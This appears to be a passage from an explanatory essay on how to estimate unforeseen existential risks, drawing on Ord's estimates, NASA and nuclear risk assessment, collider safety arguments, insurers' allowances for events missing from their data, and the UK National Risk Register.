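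Even when two rows do not overlap, one can reduce the chance of the other, because humanity can lose its potential only once. If it does so in 2050, an unforeseen danger cannot cause that loss in 2090. Actuaries call this competing risks, and it has little effect at Ord's numbers. If all the dangers occur at steady rates through the century, the chance that an unforeseen one comes first is 3.1%, compared with 3.3% if there were no other dangers. Even if all the listed risks came before any unforeseen one, the figure would fall only to 2.8%.

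A good outcome from AI could have a larger effect. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens gives four reasons why unknown risks might matter less than he had argued, and finds only one compelling, that AI matters most. He suggests that unknown risks arguably cannot pose the same level of threat as a superintelligent AI, which could take control of the future from humans, because they would not change who is in control. This seems weak, since extinction from any cause would also end human control. His point that a friendly AI could remove other risks is better, since unforeseen dangers would then be a threat only until such an AI arrived.

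Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. He gives a 50% chance that machines more intelligent than humanity will arrive within the century. Suppose that, if they do, they arrive halfway through it on average, and that unforeseen dangers stop mattering from then on, either because humans have lost control or because the machines keep them safe. If unforeseen danger is spread evenly over time, his 3.3% estimate for it falls to 2.5%. If nearly all of it would come after the machines arrive, the estimate falls to about 1.7%.

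Someone certain that such machines will arrive within ten years would count only a decade of unforeseen danger, or about 0.3%. But if AI produces a century's worth of discoveries in that decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, the reduction disappears.

Ord gave his 1 in 30 as an overall probability, so it may already allow for the chance that something else settles humanity's future first. Automatically subtracting any of this from his figure would be a mistake, because it could apply the same discount twice.

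### Would a complete classification help?

If assessors could sort every possible catastrophe into classes that do not overlap, they could give each class a probability and leave nothing out. Dickens's abandoned taxonomy, whose entries were too coarse to assign probabilities to, was meant to help him assess the objection that people have already found all the important risks. A complete taxonomy filled with known risks would have supported that objection.

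Logic alone can ensure that a set of classes covers every risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort risks by whether no people, a few people or many people trigger them, and by whether those people are unaware of the harm, aware of it or intend it. Any extinction risk fits into this scheme, although they admit that some boundaries blur.

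The classes used by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, however, do not separate foreseen dangers from unforeseen ones. They call a risk "unseen" if a small group triggers it without knowing the potential harm, and their examples are advanced AI, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. Ord's table covers all three in rows other than the unforeseen one. Conversely, a terrorist attack with a weapon that no assessor had imagined would count as a "malicious" risk, not an unseen one. Anyone who copied a probability for the unseen class into Ord's unforeseen row would therefore count AI twice and leave out the terrorist attack.

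Avin and colleagues start with the critical systems a catastrophe would have to break, which they define as systems whose disturbance could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These range from the processes inside cells to the food supply. They then ask how the failure could spread across the world and why people might fail to prevent or contain it. For example, an asteroid that nobody can deflect raises dust that spreads through the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Supervolcanoes and nuclear war could cut off food in the same way.

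This approach helps with unforeseen dangers because an assessor can examine how food might fail without knowing what would darken the sky. It is much less suitable for adding up probabilities. One pandemic can damage several systems and spread by several mechanisms, so it appears in many cells of the table, and adding up the cells would count it many times. The systems also overlap. Ocean acidity, for instance, is linked to the water, carbon and sulphur cycles.

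The classification is also incomplete. A permanent dystopia, for example, might leave all of its critical systems working. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 of these systems, which gives 135 combinations with just the three broad groups of spread mechanism, before including failures of prevention. Avin and colleagues accept that a full list of risks may not be possible, and that even searching every combination would not rule out "black swans".

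They hope instead that researchers will discover unknown unknowns by exploring the neglected combinations. An assessor who gave such a discovery its own row would have to subtract its probability from the unforeseen row to avoid counting it twice.

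## How do engineers and physicists allow for failures they have not thought of?

Engineers who build rockets and nuclear reactors also work from lists of what could go wrong, and they know the lists are incomplete. Unlike existential risk assessors, they can check their estimates against past accidents.

Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2018) explains how NASA does it. Analysts start with a problem, such as a fuel leak, and draw an event tree, a timeline that branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Then they draw a fault tree for each failure, like the diagram of the car that would not start, and follow it down to parts whose failure rates they can estimate. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up every sequence that ends in disaster gives the total risk.

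That total covers only the sequences on the list. Nuclear regulators call uncertainty about what the list omits "completeness uncertainty". Boyer tells analysts not to show their results as a pie chart, because the slices make up the whole and "we know that we don't know it all".

Analysts routinely allow for unidentified causes that could disable several parts of a system at once. Suppose a system fails only if two valves both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the valves are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But a design flaw or a maintenance mistake could disable both. In Boyer's example, 4.7% of valve failures have a shared cause, which raises the chance to 48 in a million. Adding a third valve would cut the chance to one in a billion if the valves were independent, but with the shared cause it is still about 47 in a million. Analysts don't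 need to know what the shared cause will be, but they need some idea of how often such causes occur.

Safety factors also protect against the unexpected. An engineer who makes a beam twice as strong as the calculations require has some protection against loads that nobody predicted, without having to estimate how likely they are.

### How dangerous was the Space Shuttle?

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.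 The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

At the end of the Shuttle programme, Hamlin used 30 years of experience to calculate what the risk had been at each stage (*Shuttle Risk Progression*, 2011). Orr (2015) cites her results for the first flight and one of the last. Most of the other estimates below come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

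| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| Engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Analysis that made more use of failure data, 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers, before the Challenger accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's first in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's full assessments, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |
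| Hindsight, for a flight in 2011 | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses, 2 in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The 1 in 12 figure may be somewhat too high. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and at 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing the first 24 without a loss, as it did.

The lowest official figures came from disregarding a known danger, not from failing to imagine one. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that analysts identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest danger and found that such boosters had failed in about 1 in 40 launches. NASA set that record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". A booster failure then destroyed Challenger. Comparing 1 in 100,000 with 1 in 12 therefore greatly exaggerates how much a careful list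 would have missed.

For a fairer comparison, Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents from the hindsight model, to estimate what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times that estimate just before the Challenger accident, and about three times by the 87th flight.

Even this gap mostly concerns known dangers. Engineers knew before the accidents that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated", and think extensive testing had removed most of the unknown ones before the first flight. In an existential risk assessment, these errors would belong in the estimate for a listed danger, not the estimate for unforeseen dangers.

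A more surprising change came in the 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon, a CFC, to apply the foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80%.

Risk estimates based on lists can also be too high. Jones describes an analysis that gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo went on to land six crews on the Moon. Jones attributes this success to the engineers' extraordinary care, which came partly from knowing how dangerous the missions were.

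### Do reactors melt down more often than predicted?

The first modern assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975. It put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate.

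The comparison depends on how analysts count the accidents. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident because a single event started them. They also give two other readings of the record, shown in the last two rows below.

| Way of counting | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per event | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
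| One per meltdown | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Early years only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only causes that the study covered | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |

The last row counts only Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, a factor the study had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. So the study did well at estimating the failures it listed, and the omissions account for almost all of the excess. This is better evidence about incomplete lists than the Shuttle's record, because here the causes were missing from the list.

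Three accidents are still very few. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4%, which is low but not negligible. Also, the study was about American reactors, but two of the three accidents happened elsewhere, one in a Soviet reactor with a very different design.

Some designers claim much lower rates, about one accident per million reactor-years. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, cites critics who say such claims are usually too optimistic because reactors tend to fail for reasons nobody anticipated. The worldwide accident record suggests that figure is too low for reactors as a whole, but it can't be used to test a claim about a new design because most of the reactor-years come from older designs.

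### NASA's margin for unknown risks

Engineers routinely leave a margin for extra cost or weight, but they had not usually done so for calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues propose one. A space agency first decides how much risk it will tolerate on the first flight, from all causes. It then requires the risk from listed causes to be low enough to leave room for the rest:

highest acceptable calculated risk = tolerable total risk ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

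The margin ratio is the expected risk from unknown and underappreciated causes, divided by the calculated risk. If the agency will tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew and the ratio is 4, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues base the ratio on the history of similar systems.

| Kind of system | Margin ratio |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
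| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
| New, with some of the problems in the next row | About 2 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

The early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, have the highest ratio, while the American Delta, which used parts already tested on an earlier rocket, has one of the lowest. Overall, 28% of the first five launches of new rocket types between 1957 and 1999 failed, compared with about 7% of all their launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that standard assessments underestimate early failures because they usually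 model a mature rocket, after testing and flights have exposed most of its faults.

Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio because a fix for one failure often prevents others. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing each orbiter in space to look for foam damage, which also helped it find meteoroid damage. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a narrow fix would not reduce unknown risks.

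The margin shrinks as engineers gain experience with a system. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk halved after about 40 flights on each of the four rocket systems they examined. Suppose a new rocket has a calculated risk of 1% and a margin of 4%, for a total of 5%. If the total halves every 40 flights, it is 2.5% after 40 flights and 1.25% after 80. If the calculated risk stays at 1%, the margin falls to 1.5% and then to 0.25%.

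This smooth curve is misleading for the Shuttle. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, mainly after accidents had shown NASA what to fix, and Boyer makes the same point. A run of successful flights is some evidence that a rocket is safe, but it doesn't make the rocket any safer. The margin ratios may also be too low, because the historical comparison can only include causes that people eventually discovered. A fault that never caused an accident in 135 flights could be missing from both the early estimate and the hindsight one.

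### When the calculation itself is wrong

A margin for unlisted causes of failure doesn't cover a mistake in the analysis. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the report's argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so:

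P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Multiplying conditional probabilities, as in a step-by-step model, turns this into:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

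The same two assumptions have very different effects on other estimates.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Just over 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

For the larger risks the correction is trivial, and for the largest it even lowers the estimate slightly.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases when they give drugs, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the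 *British Medical Journal* had errors.

These figures don't measure P(not A) itself. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely overturn a paper's conclusion. On the other hand, journals leave many seriously flawed papers unretracted. The evidence makes 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess at P(not A) for a careful argument, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is when the argument fails.

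Some failures come from gaps in scientific knowledge. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He could not allow for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Around 2000, some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists noted that the Moon and the stars had survived similar collisions with cosmic rays. One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe limit.

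Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A second group had at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group withdrew its reassurances about these limits and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, though it still considered the theoretical arguments for safety sufficient.

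Kent compared the physicists' limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million annual chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that is about one in a million billion per year, and he argued that the acceptable risk of a global catastrophe should be far lower still. He added that the physicists had calculated upper limits, and that the true risk might well be zero.

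Kent asked how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and Ord and colleagues asked whether anyone can trust an estimate that small. The first group's argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored observation selection. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original, though, at one in a trillion per year.

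The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was stronger because it gave three arguments instead of one. It first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Even if both arguments failed, any black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

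Ord and colleagues still wanted more work. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought that assuming so low a figure required a substantial argument.

This is the weakest point in their method. A flaw in a safety case is not itself a reason to expect disaster, since most flawed arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the calculated risk of one in a billion only doubles. Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil. They reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, dropping it is no more likely to do so than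 holding on to it. That seems right, but it means the correction depends on how plausible the danger was before anyone wrote the safety case.

They also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

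### Surprises in physical measurement

Physicists can sometimes detect unknown errors by comparing several experiments that measure the same quantity. If the results disagree by much more than their stated errors allow, at least one experiment probably has an error that nobody accounted for. Hatfield tested two ways to use such disagreements. One treats each measurement as either right or completely wrong, and the other treats every measurement as off by some unknown amount.

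One of Hatfield's cases is the creation of matter from colliding light. One experiment found 26% less than theory predicts and another found 20% more, each with a stated error of roughly 10%. If those errors were correct, chance would produce a disagreement this large only about once in 5,000 times. The usual way of combining these results with a third gives a 90% range that excludes the accepted theory's prediction. Both of Hatfield's methods widen the range enough to include it. He notes that the experiments studied slightly different versions of the process, so some of the disagreement may be real.

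Across his three main cases, allowing for unknown errors roughly doubled the ordinary uncertainty. It also made extreme results many orders of magnitude more likely, though the two methods' estimates of that likelihood usually differed by about a factor of ten. Three cases are too few to show how often physicists' stated errors are too small.

Another case is nuclear fusion, where scientists had repeatedly underestimated how much laser energy they would need for the fuel to release more energy than the laser puts in. Hatfield used an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1. One of his methods widened the 90% range to between 7 and 33 megajoules, and the other to between 4 and 73. Earlier surprises had mostly made fusion harder, but in December 2022 an American laser reached the goal with about 2 megajoules, below both ranges.

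### What carries over to existential risk?

The engineering record suggests that calculated risks for new and complex systems are generally too low, often by a factor of two to ten. Multiplying Ord's table by such a factor would be a mistake, because NASA's ratios correct totals built from specific failure sequences, whereas Ord's rows are overall judgements, some of which already allow for unknown routes to catastrophe. A ratio of 4, for example, would put the risk from unforeseen dangers at 63%, four times his 15.7% for the listed ones.

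Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe is closer to an engineer's calculation. A ratio of 1 would raise his 5.1% to about 10%, and a ratio of 4 would raise it to about 25%. His allowance of a percentage point or two implies a ratio of only 0.2 to 0.4, though it covers only AI that seeks power. The rocket record gives some reason to think this ratio is low. But his probabilities for the steps are also judgements, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right ratio.

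The correction for flawed arguments matters much less to the total. It could raise Ord's estimate for stellar explosions a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, and still add very little. To add a percentage point, the correction would need an argument with something like a 10% chance of being flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Engineers reduce their margins by finding out what failed and fixing it, as NASA did after each Shuttle accident. Humanity cannot do that after an existential catastrophe, so an assessor has less reason to lower the estimate for unlisted risks just because decades have passed without one. Near misses can partly replace accidents as a source of lessons, but only if people act on them. NASA, for example, kept launching Shuttles after seeing damage to the booster seals on earlier flights.

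Ord and colleagues suggest another check, which is whether a model also correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. For example, an assessor could compare a model of pandemics with the record of past outbreaks. This can test the estimate for a listed danger, but not for one that nobody has described.

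## How do insurers and governments provide for events missing from their lists?

Insurers have to set aside money for events missing from their records, much as engineers leave a margin for faults they have not found. An insurer must hold enough to pay the claims it expects, and it usually estimates these from past claims, which don't include events that have never happened. Actuaries, who make the estimates, call the missing cases "events not in data", or ENID.

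Solvency II, a set of EU rules that the UK also adopted, requires insurers to allow for events not in data (ENID). Article 77 of the directive requires a "best estimate" equal to the average of all future payments and receipts, weighted by probability. The directive never mentions ENID, but an average over all possible futures has to include futures unlike the past. *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016) therefore describes the requirement as indirect.

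*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2015), by a working party of British actuaries, defines the allowance for missing events as the "balancing amount" that raises an insurer's existing estimate to one covering all possible outcomes. The UK regulator, the PRA (2016), adds that the missing events need not be rare or extreme. For example, an insurer that deletes unusually large claims from its records before forecasting has to allow for similar claims in future.

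Two insurers with identical policies can therefore need different allowances. If one has already included a pending court case in its ordinary estimate and the other has not, only the second needs an allowance for it. Carlsmith's and Ord's estimates for AI also differ in what they already include.

### Working out the uplift

Suppose an insurer's records represent 99% of possible years, with an average loss of 100. The other 1% of years, which the records happen not to include, would average 2,000. The true average is:

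0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 119

The insurer has to multiply its estimate by 1.19. Such gaps in the records are normal, because an event with a 1% chance each year has a 74% chance of not occurring in 30 years of data.

More generally, if m is the share of years that the records miss, and an average missing year costs k times as much as an average recorded one, then:

uplift = 1 + m × (k − 1)

| Share of years missing | Cost of a missing year, compared with a recorded one | Uplift |
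|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 times | 1.10 |
| 1% | 20 times | 1.19 |
| 2% | 20 times | 1.38 |
| 1% | 5 times | 1.04 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1.99 |

The records contain neither m nor k. In 2011 Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates insure large and unusual risks, suggested three ways to estimate the missing part.

An insurer can look back over 30 or 40 years, count the kinds of claim nobody expected, such as those for asbestos, pollution and silicone implants, and work out their cost as a share of its reserves. This resembles counting newly recognised dangers to humanity, except that an insurer knows what each past surprise cost. Lloyd's warned that past surprises might be a poor guide to future ones.

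An insurer can also list possible events and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's examples included nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, meteor strikes and a tsunami in Florida. These risks were all foreseen but unlisted. Lloyd's conceded that it would be almost impossible to assign realistic probabilities to such losses.

Lloyd's encouraged a third method, in which the insurer fits a statistical distribution to its losses and assumes that its ordinary estimate leaves out everything beyond some point, such as the worst year in 200. The insurer then calculates how much the average loss rises when it includes those extreme losses.

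How much restoring the tail adds to the average depends heavily on the curve. With a lognormal distribution, a common choice for losses that are usually small and occasionally huge, it adds 5.6% if the 1-in-200 loss is 13 times the median and 39% if that loss is 173 times the median. The working party notes that insurers usually have very little evidence for the share of claims they assume is missing, and there may not be enough data to fit the curve either.

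Early practice varied widely. Slides by The Actuarial Profession (2012) mention an indicative uplift of 2% to 5% in Lloyd's guidance, while some firms added nothing because they thought their methods already covered the full range of outcomes. If 0.5% of years are missing, an uplift of 2% to 5% implies that those years cost only 5 to 11 times as much as the recorded ones.

Lloyd's later said that nobody should use its figures as benchmarks, and the working party knew of no reliable benchmarks. An insurer can choose its own method, but it has to justify the number to the PRA, even if it uses a simple percentage uplift.

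The working party argues that a true average should include good surprises as well as bad ones, so the allowance could in principle be negative. For example, a court might rule in the insurer's favour, or a new way of handling claims might make them cheaper. In practice, most of the examples are of bad surprises.

### Perils that catastrophe models omit

Insurers rely on computer models for hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters because their own records are too short, but these models have gaps too. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, commercial hurricane models estimated wind damage fairly well but had limited capability for floods. In Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s Comments on Cat Models* (2006), the head of loss modelling at Lloyd's said that flooding had caused as much damage in the city as the wind. Even a perfect model of the wind alone would have missed about half the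 damage there. In existential risk terms, the flood was an omitted route.

The gaps mattered again in 2011, when insurers lost heavily in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Thailand. According to Insurance Day's *Non modelled loss and cat modelling*, catastrophe modellers would remember the year as much for what they had not modelled as for what they had.

The Association of British Insurers responded in 2014 with a guide to "non-modelled risks". According to Latchman's (2014) summary, the association advises insurers to search for omissions systematically by reviewing what they insure, studying past claims and asking experts. They can then quantify each omission by using expert judgement or statistics, mapping the property exposed, or extending an existing model to cover it.

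The guide separates these omissions from uncertainty in a model's results. According to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*, the association treats that uncertainty as a matter of checking the model's accuracy. An omitted route differs from a model error in the same way. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA aims to clarify cat model uncertainties* describes a broader approach, which counts non-modelled losses as one of five sources of uncertainty. These losses can come from a missing region or peril, or from property the insurer forgot to enter.

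Lloyd's now requires syndicates to estimate natural catastrophe losses that its own model leaves out. In their returns for 2027, they must give the average loss and the 1-in-200 loss, separating the regions and perils in the model from all others. A syndicate's estimate for those outside the model can cover only perils it has thought of, unless it adds a judgement about the rest. Few existential risk assessments include an equivalent estimate.

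### Capital, limits and exclusions

Solvency II also requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, because an allowance for the average year does not protect it in a terrible one. Capital can pay for a loss from any cause, including one nobody has imagined, so some actuaries have asked whether it should cover ENID without an uplift to the estimate of claims.

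The uplift corrects an average that is too low, while capital covers the gap between the average and a bad year. The working party calls leaving out the uplift a "double whammy" because it leaves the average too low and also starts the capital calculation from the wrong balance sheet value. That calculation models how far the balance sheet might move from its current value.

Insurers tend to hold a lot of capital against risks they cannot quantify, which is expensive. Modelling such a risk can reduce the capital they need and make them more competitive. This gives them a reason to study the risks they have left out, but also to prefer models that produce low estimates.

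The 1-in-200 standard would be far too weak for humanity. An insurer that barely met it would have a 0.5% chance of failing each year, or 39% over a century. A society can tolerate that risk because other insurers and the authorities can step in when one insurer fails.

Contracts give insurers a further protection that nobody has against existential risk. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay at most £1 million in total, the claims cannot exceed £1 billion, even if the losses have a cause the insurer never imagined. An insurer can also exclude causes altogether. For instance, a travel insurer that does not cover disruption from volcanic ash needs no allowance for it.

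Insurers also limit their exposure by keeping policies short. An insurer that sells only annual policies, and agrees to them no more than a month in advance, has to consider events over the next 13 months, whereas Ord's estimate for unforeseen dangers has to cover a hundred years.

Even contractual limits can fail in unexpected ways. The Lloyd's list of possible events included courts ignoring policy conditions "for the greater good", retrospective changes in the law, and insurers not fully understanding what they had agreed to cover.

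### How the UK chooses its national risks

Governments cannot exclude a disaster from their responsibilities, but most keep a list of the disasters they expect to deal with. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to choose the risks, and a department takes charge of each one. According to a method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments then enter the likelihood and impact of each scenario in a standard spreadsheet, and expert groups check that the departments are consistent.

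For every risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. They score its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

The list is deliberately incomplete. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the assessment aims for a representative range of risks that can serve as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning. Different disasters often have the same effects. A flood, a cyber attack and a solar storm could each cut off electricity, and a hospital needs a generator in all three cases.

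Planners collect these common consequences from the listed risks and estimate the greatest plausible scale and duration of each, such as how many people might need medical treatment or shelter. Departments and local responders then prepare for the consequences, and those preparations also help when the cause is an unlisted event. Backup generators, for example, work just as well whatever caused the blackout.

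This covers an unlisted event only if its effects resemble those of listed events and are no worse. For example, if no listed risk would stop food imports for five years, the planning assumptions give nobody a reason to store five years' food. Discarding the highly unlikely versions of each risk makes this problem worse, because those versions may be the only ones with such extreme effects.

Connections between systems are also easy to miss. In evidence to the House of Lords, the engineer Jim Hall said that 15% of homes in the country were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. An assessor who considered only flooded homes would have missed most of the people affected. In 40% of the electricity failures that Hall's team simulated, other infrastructure failed too.

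### What the House of Lords found in 2021

Covid-19 severely tested this system. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021) compared the pandemic with the 2017 register, which forecast 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu but only up to 100 from other emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses. When the House of Lords (2023) debated the report, Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chairman, put actual deaths at about 211,000, more than 2,000 times the upper figure for new coronaviruses.

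Officials had foreseen the danger and listed it. In 2016 they even held an exercise that imagined a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. They described the right kind of disease but made their worst case far too mild, a model error that adding more risks to the register would not have fixed.

The death toll was well within the range for flu, so planning by consequence should have helped. Officials had assumed that a plan for flu would overlap considerably with a plan for any disease that spreads through the air. But another exercise, Cygnus, found in 2016 that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. The government had not put the exercise's main lessons into practice by 2020. The UK also lacked the capacity to test enough people for the virus.

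The committee concluded that the government should build "generalised resilience" instead of trying to forecast and reduce each risk separately. It wanted planners to concentrate on outcomes. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the committee that the country needed to be able to deal with the fallout from an event "in a non-specific way", because officials could never anticipate everything.

Several witnesses doubted that a longer list would help. Lord Ricketts said the 2020 register, which listed 38 risks, was not much of a guide to spending. David Blagden suggested that officials kept adding risks or widening the categories because they did not want to be proved wrong. Wider categories only hide the risks that officials have not foreseen, as broad headings do in an existential risk assessment.

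The committee also doubted the probabilities. It found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for deliberate attacks, and that plotting them on a grid could create false confidence. It criticised the two-year horizon, which Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit responsible for the assessment, had defended by arguing that officials could say more about the near future. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a two-year outlook led to the wrong answer. The committee also recommended that the government appoint a Chief Risk Officer, as researchers at CSER, the existential risk centre in Cambridge, had proposed.

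### What has changed by 2026

The government accepted part of this. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says that no assessment will identify every possible risk, and that the government develops generic capabilities for this reason. The 2023 register extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for deliberate attacks. It also replaced the flu scenario with a more general pandemic scenario.

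Since 2025, officials have been able to update individual risks whenever new evidence arrives, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), an article from the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that a single directorate now handles both long-term resilience and crisis response, that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and that its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread.

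The list kept growing, from 89 risks in 2025 to 95 in July 2026. Defence Online (2026) reports seven additions, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the reasons for several of them. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after a worldwide IT outage in 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of real attacks on the sector. In these cases, they added risks after such events had already happened somewhere, which is sensible for recurring disasters but would be too late for an existential one.

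One entry, "Disease X", assigns a probability to a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Officials give it a 5% to 25% chance of occurring within five years and assume that up to half the population would fall ill. They can estimate this because pandemics have happened often enough to suggest a rate. The estimate covers a small unknown part of a familiar category and doesn't help estimate the risk of unfamiliar kinds of events.

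AI appears mainly outside the grid. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that does gradual damage over years, and assesses such risks by a different method. The government also considers how AI might worsen particular emergencies, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier.

### Other official lists

The Federal Emergency Management Agency built the US National Risk Index to help state and local planners compare natural hazards. The index is narrower than the British register because it does not cover wars, cyber attacks or technological accidents. It may also become outdated sooner, since the department in charge said it planned no data updates. The department gave this as the reason it was unnecessary to follow a recommendation from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the agency test how sensitive the results are when it makes significant changes to data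 or methods.

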